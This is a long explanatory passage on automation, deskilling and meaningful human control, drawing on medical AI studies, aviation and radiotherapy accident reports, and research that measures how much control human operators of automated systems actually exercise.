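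Robots that take over the surgeon's own work are still rare. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) examined the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. It placed 86% of them at the lowest of five levels, where the robot assists but the surgeon remains in control throughout. Only 6% reached the third level, where a robot can plan part of a procedure for the surgeon to approve. In research, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2022 that its robot had sewn intestine by itself in living pigs.

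Fears that surgeons will forget how to sew because robots do it for them are therefore predictions, and the experience of pilots and endoscopists is the best available guide to them. A more immediate concern with today's robots is that the next generation of surgeons will be expected to finish an operation by hand if the robot fails, but early specialisation makes them less likely to have learned open surgery.

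### Which skills fade and who keeps the practice

| Work | Skill at risk | How soon it may suffer | Who still practises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy with AI | Searching for growths without prompts | Perhaps within three months, and perhaps reversibly | Endoscopists on days without AI |
| Mammography with AI | Finding cancers without marks or labels | Not yet measured | Radiologists who read the image before seeing the program's result |
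| Airline flying | Keeping a mental picture of the flight, and to a lesser extent precise steering | Within months for unpractised mental skills | Pilots who regularly fly without the automation |
| Robotic surgery | Operating, with or without the robot | From the start of training | Senior surgeons |

People tend to lose skill at the parts of a job they no longer do. Endoscopists still steer the camera in every examination, so they have no reason to lose dexterity, but they may search less actively. Airline pilots still read instruments every day, but the computer tracks the route. The useful questions about deskilling are therefore which tasks the machine has taken over and whether the person will ever need to do them again.

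The strength of the evidence also varies. Colonoscopy studies took measurements with real patients before and after AI was introduced, but their results conflict. Studies of pilots agree more with one another, but they took place in simulators. Beane observed in detail how trainees lost practice, but an observational study can't measure how many patients were worse off as a result.

### When a loss of skill matters

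People can lose a skill without losing control. Few can still work out a square root by hand, but engineers still control their calculations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about medicine in a letter about the Polish study, under the same title, and prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to examine every frame for growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading.

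For patients overall, the result depends on how often the doctor has to work alone. Suppose that unaided detection falls by *L* percentage points, and that detection with AI is *G* points above the old unaided level. Patients as a group gain if the program is running in more than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

of examinations. With the Polish fall of 6 points and the 8-point gain from the pooled trials, the program has to be on at least 43% of the time. If those trials compared AI with doctors who were already 6 points worse than before, the real gain is only 2 points, and the figure rises to 75%. And if the Polish results are right about both kinds of examination, detection was below its old level even with the program on, so no amount of use would make up for the loss.

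A hospital whose program almost never fails could reasonably accept some deskilling. It could also postpone examinations when the program is down, so that the doctor would never need to do the program's work. In the framework's terms, the hospital would have narrowed the moral operational design domain to situations in which the program works.

But doctors are usually there to catch the program's mistakes as well. An endoscopist who is expected to notice a growth that the program hasn't marked must do so without warning, in an examination that otherwise seems normal, and so needs unaided skill every day. If that skill has faded, the doctor's ability no longer matches their responsibility, and the hospital has to restore the skill or reduce the responsibility. PRAIM suggests that reducing the responsibility may sometimes be sensible. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist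 had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. A screening service that stopped having radiologists read those examinations would need less skill from them for those images, but it could not hold them responsible for a cancer missed in one.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. They regard the autopilot as a trusted model of skill reallocation. Studies of pilots make that comparison more worrying, because the skills that faded were among those a crew would need after a serious failure. The crew would have to land with whatever skills they still had, while a clinic can send patients home until its program is working again.

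## What accident and incident reports show

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic. The two copilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand at high altitude, in cloud and darkness. They lost control within a minute, and all 228 people on board died in the crash.

The fullest account of the accident is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents to improve safety, not to apportion blame. The BEA's investigators had the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed after almost two years.

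### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked them. When the measured speeds disagreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot at the controls raised it.

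A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain had left for a rest break eight minutes before the disconnection and returned about a minute and a half after it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The frozen probes alone did not bring the aircraft down. No display showed a wrong speed for more than about a minute. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any input from the copilot and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude.

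This crew noticed the failure, so "complacent" does not describe them well. A warning sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the copilots said aloud that they had lost their speed readings. But they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known pitch and engine power and then work out which readings are wrong.

The BEA found several reasons why they might have failed. Neither copilot had practised this procedure or manual flying at high altitude. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew saw a list of consequences and no message that clearly identified the problem. The flight director's steering guidance kept disappearing and coming back, and for about ten seconds it was set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. This guidance may have led the copilots to believe that they were doing the right thing.

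The stall warning was also hard to interpret. It had sounded briefly at the start, which could have made it seem false. It depended on a sensor reading that the computers rejected when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it sometimes stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that lowering the nose could bring the reading back into the accepted range and set the warning off again. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could therefore seem to be causing the stall.

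Besides flight 447, the BEA studied 13 cases in which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In one, the readings were wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, much longer than on flight 447. None of the crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four didn't recognise the problem. But all 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits, mostly by holding a steady attitude or descending a little.

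This comparison is valuable because accident reports rarely include the crews who managed. It suggests that pilots were normally an adequate backup for this failure. The designers expected crews to diagnose it quickly and follow the right procedure, but crews got through by flying sensibly until the probes cleared. When a crew didn't do that, nothing else could save the aircraft. The 13 cases were not a random sample, however, since the BEA needed both recorded data and a report from the crew. It left out a Brazilian flight in 2003 for lack of a crew report. The pilots of that A330 had pushed and pulled their controls to their limits, sometimes both at once, and still stayed within 600 feet of their altitude.

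In the framework's terms, aircraft and crew together failed the tracking condition, because neither responded to the obvious reason to lower the nose. The autopilot arguably behaved well, since it stopped steering when its data became unreliable. The main failure was the crew's lack of readiness to take over. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. People at Airbus, Air France and the European regulator knew that these probes could freeze. The regulator had examined the problem and decided not to require new probes, and the companies had begun to replace them voluntarily. Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. Some people understood the probes well, but they seem to have understood much less about what a surprised crew would do when the probes failed.

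Seventeen years after the AF447 crash, French courts have still not finally decided who is legally responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, according to Airbus' company statement *AF447 Flight* (2026). After a trial, a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) then convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

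The appeal court held in its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), that a message explaining the failure in its first seconds would have let the crew react properly. It found that Airbus had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths by not providing one. The BEA had named the same missing display as one factor among many. Airbus and Air France are appealing to France's highest court (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026).

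### Boeing 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to struggle against automation that kept acting on false information. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS, flight-control software, was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high. It did this by pushing the nose down, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wings met the air.

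On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. A repair firm in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

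World of Aviation reproduces the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators listed for the Lion Air accident. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were wrong, and they led Boeing and the regulator to accept a design that depended on one sensor. The flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS. An alert meant to warn the crew when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work. The investigators also found faults in the repair and maintenance of the sensor, and in how the crew handled the aircraft, followed checklists and communicated.

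One of the nine factors concerns the aircraft's previous flight. That crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. But they did not record in the logbook that they had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight, so the mechanics and the next crew had no way to know how serious the problem was. When a person compensates for a machine's fault, they can hide it, much as Bainbridge said automatic control can, and the airline learns from the event only if the crew record it and somebody reads the record.

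Complacency explains almost nothing about the Lion Air accident, because the pilots were fully occupied with the aircraft and were pulling against the software. They did not know why the aircraft was behaving as it was, because nobody had told them it had this kind of software.

MCAS failed the tracking condition because it responded to a sensor reading that did not match the aircraft's real attitude, and it kept overriding the crew despite their reasons for pulling up. The tracing condition failed because the people who understood the software assumed that its users would deal with a malfunction, while the users, who accepted responsibility for the flight, did not understand the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had described this division of knowledge for weapons. To fix these failures, Boeing would have had to disclose the system and make it depend on more than one sensor. Better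 monitoring by the pilots would not have fixed them.

Before the Ethiopian crash, however, Boeing had sent airlines a notice about what to do if MCAS activated wrongly. Investigators disagree about how much this helped. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and calls its activation "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but held that the crew could have recovered if they had managed the event properly under the existing procedures, as FlightGlobal reported. The Ethiopian agency left these comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

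Each agency's view was convenient for its own country, since Boeing is American and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state. Both could still be partly right if recovery was physically possible but too much to reasonably expect of a crew who had to pick the right procedure amid several simultaneous warnings. Whether the crew had meaningful control depends on what people in their position could realistically do, not just on whether a written procedure existed.

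### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and its operators could not tell that anything had gone wrong. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it aimed a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target. If that beam came on without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly. Earlier models had separate electrical circuits to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

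In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She went back, corrected the letter and quickly confirmed the remaining entries. The software did not register corrections made during the roughly eight seconds the radiation machine took to set its magnets. The screen showed electron treatment, but the machine was not set up to deliver it.

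When the operator started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet attached to the machine explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The screen also showed that the patient had received much less radiation than she had ordered. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, and she restarted it, as operators could, by pressing a single key. The camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day, so she could not see or hear the patient, who had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up. The beam hit him a second time, and he died five months later.

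The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the error and told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days the same operator saw the same message and another patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist then worked with her until they could produce the message whenever they wanted, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

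The operator pressed "proceed" after the error message because she had learned from many harmless pauses that it meant little, and the other evidence on her screen suggested an underdose. With the camera and intercom out of action, it's hard to see what further check was both called for and possible. An outsider might call her decision automation bias, but if she was too trusting, it was because of her experience with the machine.

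The Therac-25 failed the tracking condition because the dose depended on how fast the operator typed, which could never be a reason to give a patient more radiation. It also failed the tracing condition more completely than the 737 MAX did. Some people at Boeing knew what MCAS did, but nobody at the Therac-25's manufacturer or in the hospitals knew what the machine could do until a physicist and an operator found out.

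Leveson and Turner write that most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in what engineers asked the software to do, including conditions they forgot to consider, rather than from coding errors. MCAS, for example, did what its designers intended when it received a high reading. Testing whether a program meets its specification would not reveal such a problem.

Patients mostly blamed the manufacturer, and several sued it. But Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority carried out an official accident investigation, so outsiders have only partial information about how the company developed and checked the software.

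### Surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) used a program to sort 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

| Problem | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 14.7% |
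| Electricity arced from an instrument | 10.5% |
| An instrument moved or operated when it should not have | 8.6% |
| The system reported an error | 5.0% |
| The video or imaging failed | 2.6% |

Most of these failures have little to do with handing decisions to a machine. A broken piece of metal in a patient is serious, but it is the same kind of failure as a broken scalpel. Almost all the robots in use in those years only followed the surgeon's hands, so the reports can't show what happens when a surgeon supervises a robot that works by itself. The closest thing to a tracking failure is an instrument moving without the surgeon's intention, which appears in about 900 reports. Tracing is usually impossible to judge because such short reports seldom include what the surgeon or the manufacturer understood at the time.

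The reports do show surgeons acting as a backup. In 1,104 cases (10.4%), the team interrupted the operation because of a malfunction. Most often they changed to another surgical technique (7.3% of all reports), which works only if the surgeon can still operate without the robot. They restarted the system in 3.1% of reports and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. Some cases involved more than one of these responses.

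Alemzadeh and colleagues also estimated that, from 2007 on, about 83 injuries and deaths were reported per 100,000 robotic procedures, a rate that stayed fairly constant. Injuries, deaths and changes of technique were about twice as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most. Gynaecologists and urologists may have had more practice with the robot, but heart and chest operations are also riskier without one.

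A report in this database does not establish that the robot caused the harm, and some of the patients would have died in any operation. Many events also never reach the database. Doctors report voluntarily, and hospitals and manufacturers, which are legally required to report, must first learn of an event and recognise it as reportable. The true rate of harm from robots could therefore be lower or higher than the reported rate. The reported rate also can't be compared directly with ordinary surgery, because a surgeon's manual error there does not lead to a device report.

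### Qantas 72

Eight months before flight 447 crashed, another A330, Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, developed almost the opposite fault. Its computers accepted bad data that they should have rejected, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the ATSB, the Australian agency that investigates transport accidents.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of three units that supply flight data began to send short spikes of false values without marking them as invalid. Two minutes later, spikes in the readings for the angle of the airflow led the flight computers to push the nose down sharply. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, FlightGlobal reported. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. Nearly three minutes later, the nose dropped again, less violently.

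The pilots brought the aircraft back to level flight both times. They did not know what had caused the fault or whether it would return, so they declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. They landed about an hour later, and everyone survived.

The pilots could not have prevented the first dive, because the command that caused it was over in two seconds, too quickly for any supervisor to veto. They limited the damage by recovering from the dive, no longer relying on a system they couldn't explain, and landing the aircraft before it could fail in a worse way. This is a good reason to keep pilots on board, but it is less control than the word "supervisor" suggests.

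Their success also doesn't prove that they were better pilots than the crew of flight 447. They were flying in daylight, while flight 447's copilots were in cloud at night and made their own situation worse in the first minute. The false commands they faced soon stopped, whereas MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Crews can recover much more easily when an automated system fails briefly and then leaves them in control.

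The ATSB found that Airbus had not fully considered the effect of such spikes when it developed the software in the early 1990s. Airbus later redesigned the part of the software that handled them. The investigators never established what had triggered the spikes. According to Australian Aviation, this was the only time the flaw had caused such a dive in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That gives a meaningful rate for this one failure, and it is extremely low. But the rate would not help a crew, who could fly for whole careers without meeting the fault and would have to deal with it at once if they did.

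### The moral crumple zone

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She argues that, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral one protects the technology's reputation by letting blame fall on the nearest operator. She developed the idea mainly from the crash of Air France flight 447 and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

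At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error". The presidential commission that investigated the accident found wider problems with the management and the control room, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

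Elish thinks that something similar happened after flight 447, when American news outlets focused mainly on the pilots' part in the crash. A CNN report that she quotes as typical said that ice had blocked the probes, but did not mention until its second half that Airbus had already recognised this problem and was beginning to replace the probes. She also attributes the focus on pilots to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over to the pilot with enough notice, so after an accident like this one, it has met its specification and the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned.

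Official findings support her only in part. The BEA's summary lists a sequence of six events, five of which are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. A journalist could quote it accurately and still leave readers thinking the pilots were to blame. But the BEA explains those events by the training, the missing display, the confusing warnings and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. In the Lion Air investigation, only one of the nine factors was mainly about how the accident crew performed. Leveson and Turner attribute the Therac-25 overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's practices.

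So investigators who have had time to work usually name designers, airlines and regulators as well as the operator. This is compatible with Elish's claim, since she is writing about public perceptions, particularly in America, and expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident. She treats the Therac-25 as a counterexample partly for this reason, because the press heard about it only after people had been investigating it for some time. (She puts the delay at nearly two years from the first overdose, but the newspaper story she quotes appeared after about one.)

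Flight 447 may also not fit her own definition well. The copilots had full authority over a flyable aircraft and steered it into a stall, so in that sense they had a great deal of control. But they lacked the practice and information they needed to use it, so their ability fell short of their responsibility. The Lion Air crew had less control, because the software was working against them and they didn't know it existed. Yet the official report on that accident attributed much of the responsibility to Boeing. If operators always took more of the blame when they had less control, one would expect the report to have put more of it on the crew.

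Blame can also shift when people retell a finding. The NTSB's comment on the Ethiopian crash concerned its probable cause and whether the crew could have recovered. THISDAY (2022), a Nigerian newspaper, reported it as a conclusion that the pilots "should be partly held responsible". A pilot can contribute to a crash without deserving blame for it, but this distinction is easily lost in a news story.

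The idea is most convincing as an account of who tends to be blamed first. Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and selected headlines, so it can't show how common moral crumple zones are. But early blame can last for years. The 2026 ruling came 17 years after the crash of flight 447, and the president of the victims' families' association then said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated".

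### What the reports leave out

Accident investigators know the outcome before they examine what the crew did. Someone who reads the transcript of flight 447 already knowing that the aircraft stalled will find it hard to understand how three pilots missed it, and will probably underestimate how confusing the cockpit was. The view that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered has the same problem. The BEA tried to correct for hindsight by reconstructing what each display had shown, second by second, and by asking how other crews had reacted on 13 comparable flights, though few investigations have that many to draw on.

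Uneventful operations leave almost no record. We have no count of the times a pilot noticed a wrong setting and corrected it, or a radiation operator became suspicious and called a physicist. We also can't count the accidents that automation prevented, although Elish accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall. Accident reports can therefore prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it unfolds, but a collection of them would make both people and machines look far worse than they are.

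Legal proceedings can also give a misleading account of what caused a crash, because a court can only convict the defendants in front of it. The appeal court in Paris found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The pilots were dead and not on trial, so the ruling is not a scientific finding that their actions did not matter. The BEA did list errors they made, but its list is not a verdict against them.

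The threat of legal proceedings or dismissal can also make the facts harder to obtain. A manufacturer that expects a lawsuit has reason to say little about its software, and a nurse or mechanic who fears being fired may not report a mistake that hurt nobody. Agencies such as the BEA and the ATSB avoid assigning blame partly so that people will talk to them. The Therac-25 accidents had no investigation of that kind. A patient in Washington state received an overdose in December 1985, but Leveson and Turner found that nobody acknowledged it as a malfunction until after later accidents.

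## Attempts to measure whether control is meaningful

A hospital that wants its radiologists to have meaningful control over a mammogram program needs a way to check whether they do. Douer and Meyer calculate how much of the final decision comes from the person. Other researchers start from tracking and tracing, and combine questionnaires and interviews with records of what people do.

### A person's share of the outcome

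Douer and Meyer base their measure on entropy, which information theory uses to express how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can do better than guess. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If it lands heads 95% of the time, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, since a guess of "heads" will usually be right. The general formula is

H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

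where *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible result.

Suppose a clinician looks at a scan with the help of an AI program and either acts on it, by ordering more tests, or does nothing. Someone who knows nothing about the scan will be unsure what the clinician is going to do. They will be less unsure once they know what the program said, and the model attributes whatever uncertainty remains to the clinician. The person's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

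Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Z is the final action and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action once Y is known. For more complicated machines, Y includes everything the machine has sensed, analysed and selected. The share is always between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 scans:

| Program's output | Scans | Clinician acts | Clinician does nothing | Uncertainty about the action |
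|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.286 bits |
| Not flagged | 900 | 18 | 882 | 0.141 bits |
| All scans | 1,000 | 113 | 887 | 0.509 bits |

A tenth of the scans are flagged, so H(Z|Y) is 0.1 × 0.286 + 0.9 × 0.141, or about 0.156 bits. H(Z) is 0.509 bits. The clinician's share is therefore 0.156 / 0.509, or about 0.31.

The clinician acted on only 113 scans, and the program had not flagged 18 of them, so the figure can be that high even though the clinician overruled the program on only 23 scans.

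A high share doesn't mean good control. A clinician who ignores both the program and the scan and tosses a coin has a share of 1, while one who always follows the program has a share of 0 because its output determines what they do. The formula doesn't use the patient's true condition, so the clinician in the table would have the same share whether the 23 departures were all correct or all mistaken.

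A low share doesn't mean poor control either. If a careful clinician and an excellent program judge every scan separately and always agree, the clinician's share is 0, the same as for someone who approves everything without looking.

The share also depends on which outcome the analyst picks. For example, a suturing robot might always signal that it is ready to continue, and the surgeon might stop it in one operation out of 1,000 for a reason that no one could predict from the robot's data. The surgeon then has a share of 1 in the decision to continue or stop, despite hardly ever intervening. If the outcome is instead the position of each stitch, the surgeon's share is close to 0. Both answers are valid, so a manufacturer could choose whichever one suits it.

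### The charge that human control misleads

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator has some independent information and makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator knows how good the machine is and uses all the information as well as possible.

The operator's share then depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to 0, even though the operator can overrule every decision. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor.

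The result changes if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is below 10% when the two use similar thresholds for calling something a target, but rises to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer much worse than the program's designers did could therefore have good reason to overrule a program that is better at reading images.

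Douer and Meyer conclude that general calls for meaningful human control or a person in the loop are misleading and give designers no real guidance on how to involve people. They warn that as machines improve, organisations may keep people in place just to satisfy a regulation. These people could face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves for harm they had little part in. They think society will have to choose between letting some systems run without an operator and limiting how much it automates.

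This is a good objection to any policy that requires only a person with a veto. It is weaker against the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which engineers and managers can also exercise control. Douer and Meyer's formula counts everything the machine does as non-human, including the effects of a threshold that an engineer chose.

The model also ignores time and treats doing nothing as a decision, so it gives the same share to an operator who must approve each action and one who can only veto it. But an operator who has stopped paying attention lets a wrong action through if they only have a veto, and blocks it if the machine needs their approval. The share is also an average that ignores how much harm is at stake. What the crew did to level Qantas flight 72 would hardly affect an average over millions of flight hours.

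Still, the calculation could be useful to a hospital that calls its radiologists the decision-makers. If their share were 0.02, the hospital would have to show that they were examining the images independently and reaching the same conclusions as the program, or stop treating them as the decision-makers.

### When a larger share is worse

Douer and Meyer tested the model with 60 students, who each inspected rectangles with the help of an alert, as the actors did in the experiment with observers. They made the task easy for half the students and hard for the others by changing how much the heights of good and defective rectangles overlapped. Every student worked with both an accurate alert and a less accurate one, and learned after each rectangle whether they had been right.

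The researchers compared the share each group took with the share that would have produced the best results:

| Students' own ability | Aid | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the general pattern well. Across two experiments, Douer and Meyer report strong correlations between the model's predictions and both the share of responsibility people took and the share they thought they had.

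Students who found the task hard and had the accurate aid made the largest error, taking almost four times the best share. Together with the aid, they were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the aid alone. They would have done better by always following the aid, which would have reduced their share to 0.

These students relied on the aid too little, whereas many people in the earlier experiments on automation bias relied on theirs too much. The students had nothing else to do, could judge the rectangle at a glance and received constant feedback. Supervisors with other duties and little feedback may well rely on an aid too much.

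A sensible test would therefore compare a clinician's actual share with the best share, but the best share is hard to calculate for a hospital because the analyst needs to know how accurate the clinician is alone and how serious the clinician considers each kind of error. In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer also assumed that person and machine observe unrelated features. A radiologist and a program look at the same image and may both miss the same faint tumour, so the radiologist could contribute less than the model predicts.

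### Control that people feel and control that they have

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring whether the person feels in control, whether the person and the machine together follow the ethical guidelines, and whether their decisions fit the person's own moral values.

They tried out the idea in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Seven health professionals each sorted groups of 16 invented patients into intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round alone, the professionals worked with three versions of a software agent:

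- *Advice.* The agent recommended where to send each patient, and the professional decided.
- *Divided work.* The agent handled routine patients and passed on difficult moral choices, such as two patients who needed the last bed. The professional could take back any patient.
- *Autonomy.* The agent decided everything while the professional watched, with no way to intervene.

In the last two versions, the agent's decisions depended partly on a questionnaire that asked the professionals whether to give priority to patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. Each characteristic raised or lowered a patient's score by a quarter of a point, so two favourable ones could move someone with average symptoms from the ward to intensive care.

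But none of the professionals felt that the questionnaire gave them control. They felt in control only when they could influence decisions directly, and they felt least responsible for the patients when the agent was autonomous. In theory, setting a machine's priorities in advance is a real form of control. These professionals filled in the questionnaire once and couldn't revise their answers after seeing the results. Being able to do so might have made it feel more like control.

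The professionals felt most in control when the agent only gave advice. Yet many of them changed their decision when it disagreed, because they took its advice to represent what doctors in general would do. One said, "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise. The professionals made every decision, but they didn't understand the source they were deferring to, so the tracing condition seems less well met here than their feeling of control suggests.

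The agent also offered explanations, partly to stop people from trusting it too much. The professionals seldom read them during the task, mostly because they felt short of time, although all later called them useful. One who was watching the autonomous agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." A hospital that asks its staff afterwards whether they value explanations may therefore get a misleading answer.

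Seven people are too few for a firm comparison. One of them could not try the divided-work version because of technical problems, and the versions always came in the same order. Van der Waa and colleagues relied on what the professionals said about their own decisions and did not independently check those decisions against the guidelines. The study is best read as a trial of the method, and it mainly explored the first of the three proposed measures.

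### Scoring a firefighting robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, concentrated on tracing. They designed an evaluation method from an online discussion with five experts on meaningful human control, but didn't test a robot. The robot they had in mind would search a burning building, make routine decisions and leave morally sensitive ones, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, to a human operator. The operator could also take over decisions that the robot should have handed over but didn't.

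The method adapts an existing scheme called the cascade approach, which scores four things:

1. How much operational control the person or the robot exerts, whichever is greater.
2. How involved the person is.
3. How well the person understands the robot and can interact with it, whichever is lower.
4. How well the person understands their moral responsibility for it.

No result can be higher than the one before it, so an operator who fully accepts responsibility but cannot follow what the robot is doing gets a low final score. This fits the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both kinds of understanding.

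Verhagen and colleagues recommend keeping all the scores, because the final one can hide the cause of a problem. They compare an overloaded operator who scores 3, 3, 0 and 0 with an inexperienced one who scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help. If the only problem is that the robot sends too many messages, an engineer can reduce them, while the inexperienced operator has several things to learn.

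Some of these scores are subjective, so Verhagen and colleagues suggest adding objective tests. Researchers would pause a simulation at random moments and ask operators what is happening and what the robot will do next. They would also count how often operators step in when the robot fails to hand over a morally sensitive decision. Afterwards, they would interview operators to explore why they missed some of these cases.

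Two of the experts thought that failing to intervene mattered much more than intervening unnecessarily. That may be right for a single decision about somebody's life, but an evaluation needs to measure both. Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions, ten of which it should have passed to the operator. An operator who takes back all 100 catches every mistake without identifying any of them, and leaves the robot with nothing to do. Verhagen and colleagues also propose measuring the share of interventions that were necessary, which would be only 10% for this operator.

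The experts rejected the idea of a pass mark and thought designers should aim for the highest score. This works when a designer is choosing between two robots, but a fire service or hospital has to decide whether a system is good enough to use.

Verhagen and colleagues discuss an argument for leaving tracking out of the evaluation. Some researchers measure tracking by whether a machine responds to people's intentions, plans and values. Critics object that responsibility depends on the facts that count for or against an action rather than on what somebody wants. A child trapped in a burning room is a reason for anyone to attempt a rescue, so a robot's response to the child doesn't show who is responsible for the robot. On this view, evaluators have to determine that by tracing alone.

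The argument may be correct about how to assign responsibility, but tracking still matters. If a robot doesn't respond to trapped children, it is not under satisfactory control, even if a well-informed engineer is responsible for it.

The same researchers later tried a version of their method on users in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). The 72 participants, nearly all under 35, supervised simulated firefighting robots. Each worked with one robot that made more of the decisions itself and one that left more to the participant. Some participants saw which features of the situation had influenced the robot's choice of who should decide, while others saw the possible consequences of the decision.

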